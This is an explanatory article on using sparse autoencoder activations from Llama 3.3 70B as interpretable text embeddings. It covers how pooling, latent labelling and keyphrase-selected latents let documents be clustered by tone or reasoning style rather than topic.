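# Sparse autoencoder activations as text embeddings for clustering and retrieval

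## What are text embeddings and sparse autoencoders?

A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text and lets a computer compare texts by arithmetic. Search engines use embeddings to find documents that match a query, and analysts use them to sort large collections into groups. Most embeddings now in use are dense. They hold a few hundred to a few thousand numbers, and no single number has a readable meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal numbers as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Many of these entries correspond to something a person can name, such as mentions of dogs. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2026) proposed using them as the dimensions of an embedding.

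### Dense embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding model turns every text into a vector (an ordered list of numbers) of the same length. As *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) explains, the vectors act as positions in a space where texts of similar meaning lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

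The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. Dividing by the product of their lengths makes the result depend only on their directions. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

Here are three short reviews with invented vectors of three numbers each:

| Review | Vector |
|---|---|
| "This film is superb" | (3, 0, 1) |
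| "This film is dreadful" | (3, 0, −1) |
| "This soup is superb" | (0, 3, 1) |

Each vector has length √10, so the two film reviews have a cosine of 8/10 = 0.8 and the two enthusiastic reviews have a cosine of 1/10 = 0.1. Clustering groups texts that lie close together. An algorithm looking for two groups here would put the film reviews in one and the soup review in the other. Retrieval ranks texts by their similarity to a query. If the first review is the query, the review of the dreadful film ranks above the review of the superb soup. This ranking helps someone looking for film reviews but not someone looking for enthusiastic reviews.

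In this toy case, a user could isolate praise by keeping the third number and dropping the rest. Real dense embeddings have no such number. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every cosine unchanged, so a training method that depends only on cosines does not favor aligning praise with one coordinate over spreading it across a thousand.

### Why subject outweighs tone

Embedding models mostly learn by contrastive training, which pulls related texts together and pushes unrelated ones apart. Su, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *One Embedder, Any Task*, used a typical version. For a text x with a related partner y⁺, training tries to raise the fraction

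exp(s(x, y⁺)/γ) / Σ exp(s(x, y)/γ)

where s is cosine similarity, γ is a constant that sets how sharply differences count, and the sum runs over the partner and a batch of unrelated texts. The fraction grows as x moves towards its partner and away from the others. So the choice of partners settles what "similar" will mean. Typical partners are a title and its article, or a question and a document that answers it, and these share a subject. Naser Moghadasi (2026), in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, points out that a superb film and a dreadful film make almost ideal partners by this standard, since the two sentences differ in a single word.

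Naser Moghadasi tested eleven embedding models from 2021 to 2026 on sentences from film reviews. A linear probe (a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples) could separate positive from negative sentences with up to 91.3% accuracy, so the vectors do encode sentiment. Yet the average cosine similarity between two sentences with the same sentiment was only 0.003 to 0.064 higher than between two with opposite sentiment. In Qwen3-Embedding-4B, the model with the best probe score, the direction that separates positive from negative sentences accounts for 4.3% of the variation among the vectors, and cosine similarity also reflects all the other variation. Ranking sentences by cosine similarity to find others with the same sentiment gave that model a mean average precision of 64.3 out of 100, compared with about 50 for a random order.

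The ranking score is better evidence than the cosine margins because the scale of cosines varies between models. Naser Moghadasi's margins for news topic, which contrastive training should favour, were also small, at 0.02 to 0.08. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) reports that random pairs of comments have an average cosine of 0.111 under one model, 0.520 under another and 0.924 under a third. Under the second model, the average also rises from 0.452 to 0.612 when the same comments run to 150 words instead of ten. A cosine of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated texts of that length score under the same model.

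Sentiment is only one kind of tone, but other stylistic properties behave in much the same way. Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *StyleDistance*, had GPT-4 write pairs of near-exact paraphrases that differ in one of 40 style features, such as active against passive voice. The pairs averaged 0.88 on a standard similarity model. Icard, Zve and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Style Beyond Topics*, compared 73 of Raymond Queneau's retellings of one incident on a bus, each in a different style, with 73 of Félix Fénéon's tiny news items, which cover many subjects in one style. Fénéon's items spread out more widely in nine of twelve models in French and eleven of twelve in English. Style still left a mark: when GPT-4o rewrote the Fénéon items in Queneau's many styles, they spread further in every model. (These distances come from a projection of the vectors down to two dimensions, which can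 distort them.)

The largest test, in *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026), compared 40 models on 96 style datasets. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a leading general-purpose embedding model, scored 34.7, slightly below the 36.5 achieved by counting function words such as "the" and "you". The best model trained specifically for style scored 50.8.

### Telling the model what to compare

One remedy is an instruction-tuned embedding, which depends on both the text and a written request, such as "represent this text by its style". Su and colleagues built an early model of this kind, INSTRUCTOR. It joins the request to the text, processes them together and averages the results into one vector, so changing the request changes the vector. It was trained on 330 datasets with instructions attached. Most of the instructions described tasks and domains, like "Represent the Medicine statement for retrieval".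 The mid-sized INSTRUCTOR averaged 58.4 over 70 tests, compared with 55.1 for the model its training started from. In *Answer is All You Need*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) treat the request as a question about the text and embed the expected answer, so that texts with the same answer get similar vectors.

Telling an embedding model which aspect of a text to focus on can make a large difference. *Lend Me Your Eyes* (Luo and Chatziafratis, 2026) gives the example of an article about a business deal in Japan, which belongs with business news when sorting by topic and with news from Japan when sorting by country. The paper also tests whether a model places a customer's message closer to one with the same emotion when the question is about emotion, and closer to one with the same intent when it is about intent. A model that ignores the question scores 100 and a perfect one scores 200. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B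 scored 190 with instructions. But on a dataset where every pair of sentences had its own instruction, its similarity scores had almost no correlation with the reference ratings. Luo and Chatziafratis suspect that training with one instruction per task teaches a model to shift all of a task's vectors together, without picking out the words relevant to the question.

Even when the request works, the vector is unreadable, so someone who asks for style and gets four groups cannot tell from the numbers whether the texts were grouped by style. A specialist can instead train a small extra network for one property. Naser Moghadasi did this for sentiment with 4,000 labelled sentences and raised the retrieval score of Qwen3-Embedding-4B from 64.3 to 90.3. In the three models checked, the resulting vectors scored 38 to 41 points lower on a test of general similarity, and each new property would need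 its own labelled examples.

### Earlier embeddings with readable dimensions

Readable embeddings are older than dense ones. The simplest kind has a dimension for every word in the vocabulary, and its value is how often that word occurs in the text. Such a vector doesn't show that "superb" and "magnificent" have similar meanings. Topic models group words that tend to occur together and record how much of each group a document contains, which captures themes but rarely tone. Some researchers chose axes by hand, such as good to bad, and placed words along them, but this only covers the axes they thought of. In a later variant, *LDIR* (2025), each dimension measures how closely a text relates to one reference text.

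*Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) makes each dimension the answer to a yes/no question put to a language model. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about a study showing that exercise is healthy. Asking whether the sentence concerns health, whether it concerns politics and whether it describes research gives the vector [1, 0, 1]. Because the dimensions are questions in plain English, one can select the relevant ones. Benara and colleagues had GPT-4 write 25 questions for each of four datasets, pooled all 100 into one embedding, and then had GPT-4 keep only those relevant to each dataset, about 26 on average. This doubled the gap between the distances separating texts in different categories and those separating texts in the same category,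 from 0.095 to 0.191, although for a dataset of emotions the gap rose only from 0.046 to 0.057.

One drawback is that every question needs its own call to the language model for every text. Benara and colleagues avoided much of this computation by training one small model to answer all 674 questions in their main experiment at once, and its answers matched the large model's 88.5% of the time. The other drawback is that a person or a machine has to come up with the questions first. It is also unclear how specific the questions should be. Oda and colleagues found that 13,914 narrow questions performed only slightly better than 3,462 broader ones.

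### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE gets its dimensions from a model's own activity, without a list of questions. When a language model processes a text, it works token by token (a token is a word or part of one), and at each layer it holds an activation vector x for the current token. The SAE has two steps. An encoder turns x into a code a, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from that code:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

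x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are tables of learned weights, b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, and σ is a non-linear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Each entry of a is called a latent and has a corresponding column in W_dec, which is a direction in activation space. The second equation therefore rebuilds x as an offset plus a weighted sum of these directions. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error ‖x − x̂‖².

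The number of latents is the dictionary width, and it exceeds the number of entries in x. Without another constraint, the network could copy its input and nobody would learn anything, so training limits how many latents may be active. One method penalizes activation, but this also shrinks the active values below their true size. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid this by keeping the k largest latents and setting the others to zero, where k is the sparsity level. Their x was a dense embedding of a scientific abstract, with 1,536 numbers. The three SAEs they mainly studied had widths of 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216, with k at 16, 32 and 64. Jiang and colleagues used an SAE with 65,536 latents on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. This gives one code per token, so pooling is needed to merge a document's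 codes into one vector.

SAE latents are often readable, even though the error term does not measure readability. The usual explanation starts from superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents many more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This is possible because any one text involves only a few of the concepts. An SAE under a tight limit on active latents then does best with directions that recur across many inputs, and those are often the concepts themselves. Suppose a set of reviews covers ten subjects, each either praised or panned. With two latents active at a time, the SAE needs only twelve directions: ten for the subjects and two for the verdicts. With only one active, it needs twenty, one for each combination, such as "praised film". Both dictionaries are sparse and reconstruct their input, but only the first has a latent for praise. Latents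 therefore tend to be readable, but the concepts they represent depend on the dictionary's size and limits. In wider dictionaries, several specific latents often replace one broad one, an effect known as feature splitting.

A latent is one dimension of the autoencoder's code, and a feature is the property of text that the latent appears to track. A label is a short description of that feature, usually written by another language model. For the labels they generated themselves, Jiang and colleagues gave a model ten phrases that activate a latent and ten that don't, and asked it to describe what the first ten have in common. In their example, latent 42 is labeled "mentions of dogs". Because the label is a guess from twenty phrases, it could look convincing even if the latent responds to pets in general or only to some breeds of dog.

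Suppose, though, that the labels are right and an SAE describes the three reviews with four latents labelled "films", "food", "praise" and "blame". The review of the superb film becomes (3, 0, 1, 0), the review of the dreadful film (3, 0, 0, 1) and the review of the superb soup (0, 3, 1, 0). With all four latents, the two film reviews have a cosine similarity of 0.9 and the two enthusiastic reviews 0.1, much as before. With only "praise" and "blame", the similarity of the film reviews falls to 0 and that of the enthusiastic reviews rises to 1. When an embedding's dimensions have names, a user can choose which ones count towards similarity, without new training or labelled reviews.

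## How is a document turned into a sparse autoencoder embedding?

The review vectors above are invented. To get real ones, Jiang and colleagues pass each document through a language model, apply an SAE to the model's activations at every token, and combine the results into one vector by taking each latent's highest value across the tokens. The model, the SAE and most of the labels already existed, so they trained nothing themselves.

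### From text to token codes

A language model called the reader model, in this case Llama 3.3 70B, processes each document without being asked a question or generating an answer. At layer 50 of 80, the SAE takes each token's activation vector as input. The company Goodfire had trained this SAE on Llama's activations over LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots. For each token, the SAE outputs 65,536 values, nearly all of them zero. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, an earlier account of the same project, reports an average of 121 active latents per token.

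Llama works through a text from left to right, so the activation vector at a token reflects that token and everything before it. The word "great" can get one code after "the food was" and a different one after "an hour late, just". A latent can therefore track sarcasm or hedging even when no single word expresses it. For the same reason, the latent may become active a few tokens after the relevant words, for instance on the full stop.

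Interpretability researchers normally apply an SAE to the model they want to explain. Here the aim is to describe texts, so Llama alone can process chatbot answers, news articles and film plots, regardless of their source. The embedding records how Llama represents the text. If a latent labelled "hedging" is active on an answer from GPT-5, the answer probably reads as hedged, but the activation is not direct evidence that GPT-5 was uncertain.

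The model that reads the documents may not need to be so large. Jiang and colleagues compared their SAE with one for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B that had, as far as they knew, the same design, width and training data. The larger model's latents matched their labels better on GPT-5's answers to chat prompts, but there was no clear difference on biology abstracts or on the Pile (a mixed collection of web pages, papers and code). The test covered only 100 common latents per dataset, so it doesn't show whether a small model also works for rare properties.

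Goodfire's service accepted at most 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,500 English words, so Jiang and colleagues only used texts shorter than that. A longer document would have to be split into pieces or processed with an SAE that the user runs directly. Goodfire also provided labels for only 61,521 of the 65,536 latents. Jiang and colleagues think the rest may be missing because Goodfire removed many harmful features, which would matter to someone looking for harmful text. There were even fewer distinct labels, because some latents shared one. Nick and Lily counted 537 latents labeled "Offensive request from the user".

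### Pooling: one vector per document

At this point a 50-token text has 50 codes and a 2,000-token text has 2,000. Pooling turns each set into a single vector of the same length. Take the four-token text "First pay the fee" and three latents, with invented activations:

| Latent | First | pay | the | fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cost | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| sequence words | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| question | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

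Taking each latent's maximum gives (3, 2, 0). The sum is (4, 2, 0), and dividing it by the number of tokens, four, gives a mean of (1, 0.5, 0). Binarising replaces every value above zero with 1, which gives (1, 1, 0).

The maximum keeps only a latent's strongest activation anywhere in the text, so it ignores the second mention of cost and would ignore twenty more. A single mistaken activation of 3 also counts as much as a correct one. The sum and the mean count every mention, so a single stray activation matters less in a long text. But they favour latents that are weakly active almost everywhere, such as ones for punctuation, over a latent that is strongly active once. Binarising discards the strength of activations, so a text that contains a little sarcasm and one that is sarcastic throughout get the same entry for sarcasm.

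Some of these choices don't always affect the result. SAE activations are never negative, so a latent's sum is above zero exactly when its maximum is, and binarising at zero gives the same vector after either kind of pooling. The sum and mean vectors point in the same direction, since one is a multiple of the other, so they give identical cosine similarities. The choice between them matters only for measures that depend on the vector's length.

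Jiang and colleagues always start with each feature's maximum activation across a document's tokens. For retrieval, they keep these values so that texts with stronger activations can rank higher. For clustering, and for counting how many documents in a collection have a property, they binarise the values, so a property counts as present if its feature is active on at least one token. *InterpEmbed*, a software toolkit for this kind of analysis, computes the activations and stores them as sparse vectors, so later analyses can reuse them without running the reader again.

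### What happens as documents get longer

Length affects each kind of pooling differently. Suppose the text repeats itself, or continues with four tokens that activate none of the three latents (and suppose, for simplicity, that a repeated token gets the same code both times):

| Text | Maximum | Sum | Mean | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 2, 0) | (4, 2, 0) | (1, 0.5, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
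| Repeated | (3, 2, 0) | (8, 4, 0) | (1, 0.5, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Continued | (3, 2, 0) | (4, 2, 0) | (0.5, 0.25, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |

The sum grows with repetition and the mean shrinks with dilution. The maximum and the binary vector look immune to length here, but only because the added tokens bring in nothing new. Real text does. If every latent were active on an average share of tokens, 121 in 65,536, and each token were independent of the others, the chance that a given latent is active at least once in n tokens would be

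1 − (1 − 121/65,536)ⁿ

That is about 17% for a text of 100 tokens and 97.5% for one of 2,000. The true figure for long texts is surely much lower, because activations come in bursts. A latent for dogs is active many times in an article about dogs and never in most others. Still, a long document has more active entries than a short one, including more mistaken ones, and two long documents can look alike partly because they are long. Comparing texts of similar length avoids most of this problem. Requiring more than one active token before counting a property as present also helps, but it risks missing properties that appear only once.

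### Evidence on pooling

The most direct comparison is in *Latent Terms*, which tested search by subject. Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the token activations of existing retrieval models, with 32,768 latents and 16 active per token. Summing the codes worked slightly but consistently better than taking the maximum, though they don't report the size of the gap. They attribute this to repeated activations being cumulative evidence, which the maximum throws away. This makes sense for search, because a document that keeps returning to volcanoes is probably a better result for a query about volcanoes than one that mentions them once.

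Their sum isn't a raw sum, however. They take its square root, so that four times as much activation only counts double, and then apply BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by the words they contain, with latents in place of words. If f is the square-rooted sum for one latent, the document earns

f(k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁K), where K = 1 − b + b × (document length / average length)

The score is then weighted by how rare the latent is and how strongly the query activates it. With the default settings, k₁ = 8 and b = 0.7, an f of 4 gives a score of 3.0 in a document of average length and about 2.0 in one twice as long. The formula corrects for repetition and length, the two weaknesses of a sum. The result supports sums with these corrections, but a raw sum might well do worse than a maximum.

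Whether a latent is active, rather than how strongly, seems to carry most of the information needed to sort texts into known categories. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025), classifiers trained on binarised sums of latent activations outperformed those trained on the model's raw activations or on word counts. Keeping only the 20 or 50 strongest latents at each token sometimes improved results further, but usually by a small margin. Because a classifier learns from labelled examples which latents to ignore, it can filter out noise that might still spoil a clustering.

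Longer documents have had less testing. Zhang, Liu and Du (2025), in *SAE-FiRE*, summed activations over transcripts of companies' earnings calls, up to 20,000 tokens each, to predict whether the next earnings would beat analysts' forecasts. Their method was right 79.3% of the time, and a classifier that used only the model's activation at the last token was right 76.1% of the time. They credit the sum with capturing patterns across the whole call, but their method also selected the 1,500 most useful latents first. Without that step, a neural network trained on the sums reached 77.4%, and one trained on last-token activations reached 77.0%. Selecting latents may therefore have helped more than summing them. They don't compare summing activations with taking the maximum.

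Nick and Lily make the opposite case for long texts. Their SAE method had a larger lead over dense embeddings on long, convoluted reasoning traces than on other data. They suspect this is because taking the maximum preserves one clear instance of a property however much other text surrounds it. The arithmetic supports this hypothesis, but Jiang and colleagues still list pooling among the choices that could be refined. On present evidence, the maximum is a sensible default for detecting whether a property occurs at all, and a corrected sum is a sensible default for measuring how much of a document it takes up.

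### How the latents get their labels

The pooled vector is readable only if its entries have labels. As in the "mentions of dogs" example, a language model writes each label by comparing ten texts that activate the latent with ten that don't. Jiang and colleagues pick both sets at random and, in the activating texts, put double angle brackets around every token with an activation above zero. They ask the model to be as specific as it can and, if possible, to name one property rather than a list. They also tell it to consider the words before each marked token, because of the delay described above, and to ignore activations on the marker that ends a text. The model returns a short label and a sentence of the form "This document contains X".

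Each latent is labelled only once, and its label then applies to every document. Jiang and colleagues reused Goodfire's labels, which came from chat data, most of the time. They relabelled latents when a result depended on them, such as the 200 latents whose frequency differed most between two collections. The new label describes what activates the latent in the texts under study, and it can differ a good deal from the old one. In their work on OpenAI's models, they changed one latent's label from poetic descriptions of natural phenomena to passages that personify objects and settings. Both labels might be accurate, but based on different samples.

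Random inactive texts are mostly unrelated to the latent's feature, so they rarely show how narrow it is. If a latent responds only to legal contracts, ten random texts without contracts may contain no other legal writing, and the label "legal language" will correctly separate the ten active texts from the ten inactive ones. For the active texts, O'Neill and colleagues used the five that activated a latent most strongly instead of a random sample. Strong examples make the central idea easier to spot, but random ones better represent the weaker activations, which are also included when the embedding takes a maximum or a sum.

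### Encoding chunks instead of tokens

An SAE that works on individual tokens uses much of its capacity to encode token-level details, such as the particular word and its formatting, because it has to reconstruct each activation vector. Only a few latents can be active at once, so the ones that encode these details leave fewer for other information. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead averages the activations over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens and gives the average to the SAE.

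Averaging before the SAE can give a completely different result from averaging after it. Suppose the SAE can keep only one latent at a time. A four-token passage about a trial activates "legal proceedings" at 2 on every token. Each token also activates a latent for its own word, at 3 on that token and 0 on the others. If the SAE encodes the tokens one by one, it keeps the word latent each time, and "legal proceedings" never appears, whatever the pooling method. Averaging first brings each word latent down to 0.75 and leaves "legal proceedings" at 2, so the SAE keeps that one. This works because the encoder is linear up to the point where it selects the strongest latents. But averaging first can also lose brief events. A latent at 3 on one token of a 512-token chunk averages less than 0.006 and is unlikely to be selected, whereas taking the maximum over the tokens' SAE codes would keep it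 at 3.

Wang and colleagues trained three kinds of chunk-level SAE on activations from the language model Qwen3.5-9B-Base, each with 65,536 latents and an average of 128 active per chunk. Mean-Chunk takes a chunk's average activation and reconstructs it. Cross-Chunk instead predicts the average activation of a neighbouring chunk from the same document, which the language model processes separately. Details specific to one chunk don't help with this prediction, so training favours what the two chunks share. Joint-Chunk does both, using half of its latents for the neighbour.

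Researchers sampled 1,000 latents from each SAE to see how many track meaning, and looked at ten texts that strongly activated each one. A latent passed if at least six of the ten texts shared a concept that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, could explain. In Mean-Chunk, 34.8% of the sampled latents passed, compared with 17.2% in a standard token-level SAE with the same width and training text. The difference was larger in a test on backtracking, where a writer abandons one line of reasoning for another. With cue words such as "wait" removed, Mean-Chunk still found 66% of the cases, while two token-level SAEs each found under 5%.

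Another test measured how well SAE embeddings match a passage to another from the same document when the two have few words in common. Cross-Chunk ranked the right passage in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best token-level SAE. This is less surprising because Cross-Chunk was trained to predict a neighbouring passage. The token-level SAEs in this test also averaged their codes over the passage, so the result is weak evidence about how they would perform with the maximum, which Jiang and colleagues use. Neighbouring passages mostly share their subject. A consistently formal style would also carry over from one to the next, but a single sarcastic aside would not, so Cross-Chunk is a doubtful choice for finding properties that appear only briefly.

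### Encoding a finished dense embedding

O'Neill and colleagues instead apply the SAE to the finished dense embedding of a whole document. They embedded the abstracts of 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 computer science papers with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, and trained separate SAEs for the two fields. Each abstract has a single vector, so it gets a single code and needs no pooling. This option takes by far the least computation for anyone who already has embeddings, since the documents don't have to go through a reader model again. The decoder can also turn an edited code back into an ordinary embedding, so a user can adjust a search query by editing its code.

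The code can describe much less. For a document of 1,024 tokens, the token-level SAE of Jiang and colleagues produces about 124,000 activations, with many repeats. A chunk-level SAE working on 128 tokens at a time produces about 1,000. The main SAEs of O'Neill and colleagues produce at most 64 for the entire document. A code this short can cover the main subjects and a few general qualities, but minor properties may be left out. It also can't show where in the document a property occurs, so a labelling model gets whole abstracts with no marked tokens.

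The labels may nevertheless be easier to get right. *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure* reports higher interpretability scores for SAEs of this kind than for SAEs trained on language model activations. This is plausible because a topic such as "papers about exoplanets" is easier to name than the circumstances in which a latent activates on a comma.

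The more basic limit is that an SAE can't recover information the dense embedding has already lost. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict, from a chatbot response's dense embedding, which latents of their token-level SAE were active on the response. Some latents were much harder to predict than others that were about equally common. The hardest included latents for web addresses, command-line options and mentions of a model's knowledge cutoff, which may appear in only one place in a response and have little effect on what it is about. Latents for musical artists, renewable energy and religious ceremonies were among the easiest. A latent for German punctuation was also easy to predict, presumably because the embedding reflects which language a text is in, so the division isn't simply between subject and style. SAEs on dense embeddings can also learn latents for properties other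 than subject, and O'Neill and colleagues found some for humorous writing and for critiques of scientific theories. These properties probably affect the whole abstract, which makes them more likely to show up in its embedding than one odd sentence would be.

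## How can documents be grouped by tone or reasoning style instead of topic?

Once every document has a vector of activations on labelled latents, a user can group documents by tone using only the latents whose labels concern tone. Jiang and colleagues call this targeted clustering, and *InterpEmbed* lists it among its uses as "directed clustering". It needs only a phrase such as "step by step reasoning", whereas earlier methods for steering a clustering usually need examples from the user, such as pairs of documents that belong together or a few labelled members of each group.

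### From a request to a set of latents

The user's own phrase is sometimes enough to find the right latents, but not for a request like "cluster by news topic", because a latent for football probably has a label closer to "sports" than to "topic". Jiang and colleagues therefore add an optional step in which a language model turns the request into several keyphrases. They ask for two to four phrases for a property with few possible values, such as sentiment, and up to ten for one with many, such as genre. Each phrase should name one concept that a latent might track, and opposites such as "positive" and "negative" should both appear. They also tell the model to avoid catch-all words like "style", which could match the labels of many unrelated latents.

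A dense embedding model then converts the keyphrases and all the latents' labels into vectors, and the program keeps the latents whose labels are most similar to each phrase, typically 100 per phrase, or about 0.2% of the labeled latents. If there are several phrases, it keeps every latent selected for at least one of them. Keeping more latents per phrase captures more of the relevant ones, but the additional ones match the request less well.

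Dense embeddings group documents poorly by tone, but they can still be used to search latent labels for a tone. The label "sarcastic remarks" has sarcasm as its subject, and dense embeddings are good at comparing subjects. The search does depend on accurate labels. If a latent responds to sarcasm but has the label "political commentary", a search for sarcasm will miss it.

The last preparation is to binarise the remaining entries, which turns each document into the set of selected latents that are active in it.

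### Measuring how much two documents share

To compare two documents, Jiang and colleagues use Jaccard similarity, the number of latents active in both documents divided by the number active in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Jaccard similarity is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. It ignores latents that are inactive in both documents, which matters a lot for sparse vectors. If two documents each have 1,000 active latents out of 65,536 and share none, their Jaccard similarity is 0, even though they agree on 97% of the entries because nearly all are zero in both.

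Here are four invented solutions to maths problems. The latent "sequence" stands for words like "first" and "then", and the latent "connective" stands for words like "so" and "since".

| Solution | Active latents |
|---|---|
| A | money, price, sequence |
| B | money, price, connective |
| C | time, speed, sequence |
| D | time, speed, connective |

A and B share two latents out of the four that occur in either, so their similarity is 0.5. A and C share one out of five, which gives 0.2. Keeping only "sequence" and "connective" reverses the order:

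| Pair | All latents | Two reasoning latents |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, C and D (same topic) | 0.5 | 0 |
| A and C, B and D (same style) | 0.2 | 1 |
| A and D, B and C (neither) | 0 | 0 |

The solutions in the middle column group by topic only because each has two latents for its subject and one for its style. With one for the subject and two for the style, they would group by style without any filtering. Nick and Lily see this equal weighting of latents as a basic limitation, since nobody trained the SAE or the reader model to make its activations reflect how similar two texts are. A property's influence depends on how many latents the dictionary has for it. Filtering partly solves this by giving every unselected latent a weight of zero, but the selected ones still count equally, so ten latents for sequence words would affect the grouping more than one for connectives.

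Jaccard similarity also penalises differences in set size. If one document has 10 selected latents and another has 40, their similarity can't exceed 10/40 = 0.25, even if the larger set contains all of the smaller one. A short solution and a long one can therefore look different despite having the same style. A document with none of the selected latents has zero similarity to any document that has some, so a very narrow selection can leave it without a natural group.

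### Finding the groups

Jaccard similarity gives each pair of documents a score, which makes 499,500 scores for a collection of 1,000 documents. Spectral clustering treats the documents as a network, using the scores as the strengths of the links between them. It then divides the network into groups that have strong links within them and weak links to each other.

For two groups, the method gives each document i a number fᵢ and makes this total as small as possible:

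Σ Sᵢⱼ (fᵢ − fⱼ)²

Sᵢⱼ is the similarity between documents i and j, and the sum runs over all pairs. A pair with high similarity adds a lot to the total unless its two numbers are close, so minimizing the total gives similar documents similar numbers. Giving every document the same number would make the total zero without distinguishing any of them. To rule this out, the numbers must add up to zero and their squares must add up to a fixed amount.

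In the example, dividing the solutions by topic means giving A and B the number 1 and C and D the number −1. Each pair that the division separates adds its similarity times (1 − (−1))² = 4 to the total, and the other pairs add nothing. The method chooses the division with the smaller total. With all the latents, the total is 4 × (0.2 + 0.2) = 1.6 for the topic division and 4 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 4 for the style division, so the method divides the solutions by topic. With only the two reasoning latents, the total is 4 × (1 + 1) = 8 for the topic division and 0 for the style division, so the method divides them by style.

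The best numbers form an eigenvector (a vector that a matrix only stretches or shrinks) of the graph Laplacian, the matrix D − S, where D is a diagonal matrix containing each document's total similarity to the others. Standard software finds such vectors quickly, without trying every division. For more than two groups, the method takes several eigenvectors, which together give each document a position in a space with few dimensions. A simpler algorithm, usually k-means, then assigns each document to the group whose average position is nearest. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) describes the approach as easy to implement and very often better than traditional algorithms such as k-means alone.

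The user still has to choose the number of groups, and every document goes into exactly one. Assigning each document to one group works better for properties such as the language of a text than for properties that can easily occur together, such as the use of "first" and "so" in a solution.

### Describing the groups

To find out what the documents in a group have in common, Jiang and colleagues compare how often each latent is active inside the group and outside it. In the style grouping above, "sequence" is active in 100% of the group containing A and C and in none of the other group, a difference of 100 percentage points. "Money" is active in half of each group, so its difference is zero. The description of the group containing A and C should therefore mention sequence words.

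For each group, a language model receives the five latents with the largest differences and the five documents most similar to the rest of the group. It receives this evidence for all the groups at once and has to write a different description for each, or "UNCLEAR" if it can't find what a group has in common. Requiring different descriptions makes the groups easier to tell apart, but it may also exaggerate small differences between them. A user can check for this by looking at the latents that led to each description. With an embedding whose dimensions are unnamed, the user would have only the example documents to check.

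### Judging a grouping without known categories

Most collections don't come with correct groups to compare against. In these cases, Jiang and colleagues measure how well the descriptions fit and whether the groups are new.

Per-cluster accuracy measures how well the groups' descriptions match their texts. A language model reads a text and the descriptions of all the groups, then chooses the group that fits best. A group's accuracy is the share of its texts that the model assigns to it. With three groups, choosing at random would give about 33%. Jiang and colleagues prefer this to measures of how compact the groups are, because a compact group isn't necessarily useful to someone exploring the data.

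On this measure, a group's score doesn't fall when the model wrongly assigns it texts from other groups. If one description were so broad that the model chose it every time, that group would score 100% and the rest would score zero. Jiang and colleagues tell the model not to default to the most generic group, which should reduce the problem. A low score could mean either that the group's texts have little in common or that its description is bad.

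The other measure tests whether a dense embedding already places a group's members close together. It starts from conductance, the share of a group's links that lead outside the group:

φ = (similarity between members and non-members) / (similarity between members and all documents)

Lower conductance means a better-separated group. Because the value depends on the group's size, Nick and Lily compare it with the conductance of random sets of the same size. If μ is the average for the random sets and σ is their standard deviation, the z-score is

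z = (φ − μ) / σ

Suppose a dense embedding gave the four solutions the same similarities as the full set of latents did. The topic group of A and B would have a conductance of 0.4/1.4 = 0.29, and the style group of A and C would have 1/1.4 = 0.71. The average conductance across all possible pairs is 0.67, with a standard deviation of 0.29. The z-scores are therefore −1.3 for the topic group and 0.2 for the style group.

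A strongly negative z-score means the group was already visible in the dense embedding. A score near zero means the group looks like a random selection in the dense embedding. The SAE embedding could be capturing something the dense one barely reflects, or the group could be close to random. A score near zero is therefore interesting only if the accuracy is well above chance.

### News paragraphs with known properties

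In one test, Jiang and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by creating texts with known properties. A language model wrote 960 news paragraphs that varied independently in four respects:

| Property | Values |
|---|---|
| Topic | health, technology, sports, politics |
| Sentiment | positive, negative |
| Temporal framing | past, present, future |
| Writing style | factual, narrative |

Since the properties are independent, grouping the paragraphs perfectly by topic doesn't help find the narrative ones. For each property, Jiang and colleagues gave a language model a short request, had it generate keyphrases, and kept the 100 latents closest to each phrase. They then matched the resulting groups to the true categories, choosing the matching with the most agreement.

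The SAE embeddings separated the paragraphs well by each of the four properties, while OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Instructor-Large mostly grouped them by topic every time. This is unsurprising for text-embedding-3-large, which had no way of receiving an instruction about which property to use. Instructor-Large, a version of the 2022 INSTRUCTOR model, does take a written instruction, so its failure is more informative. A current instruction-tuned model might do better, since Luo and Chatziafratis found that the newer Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B could switch between comparing messages by emotion and by intent.

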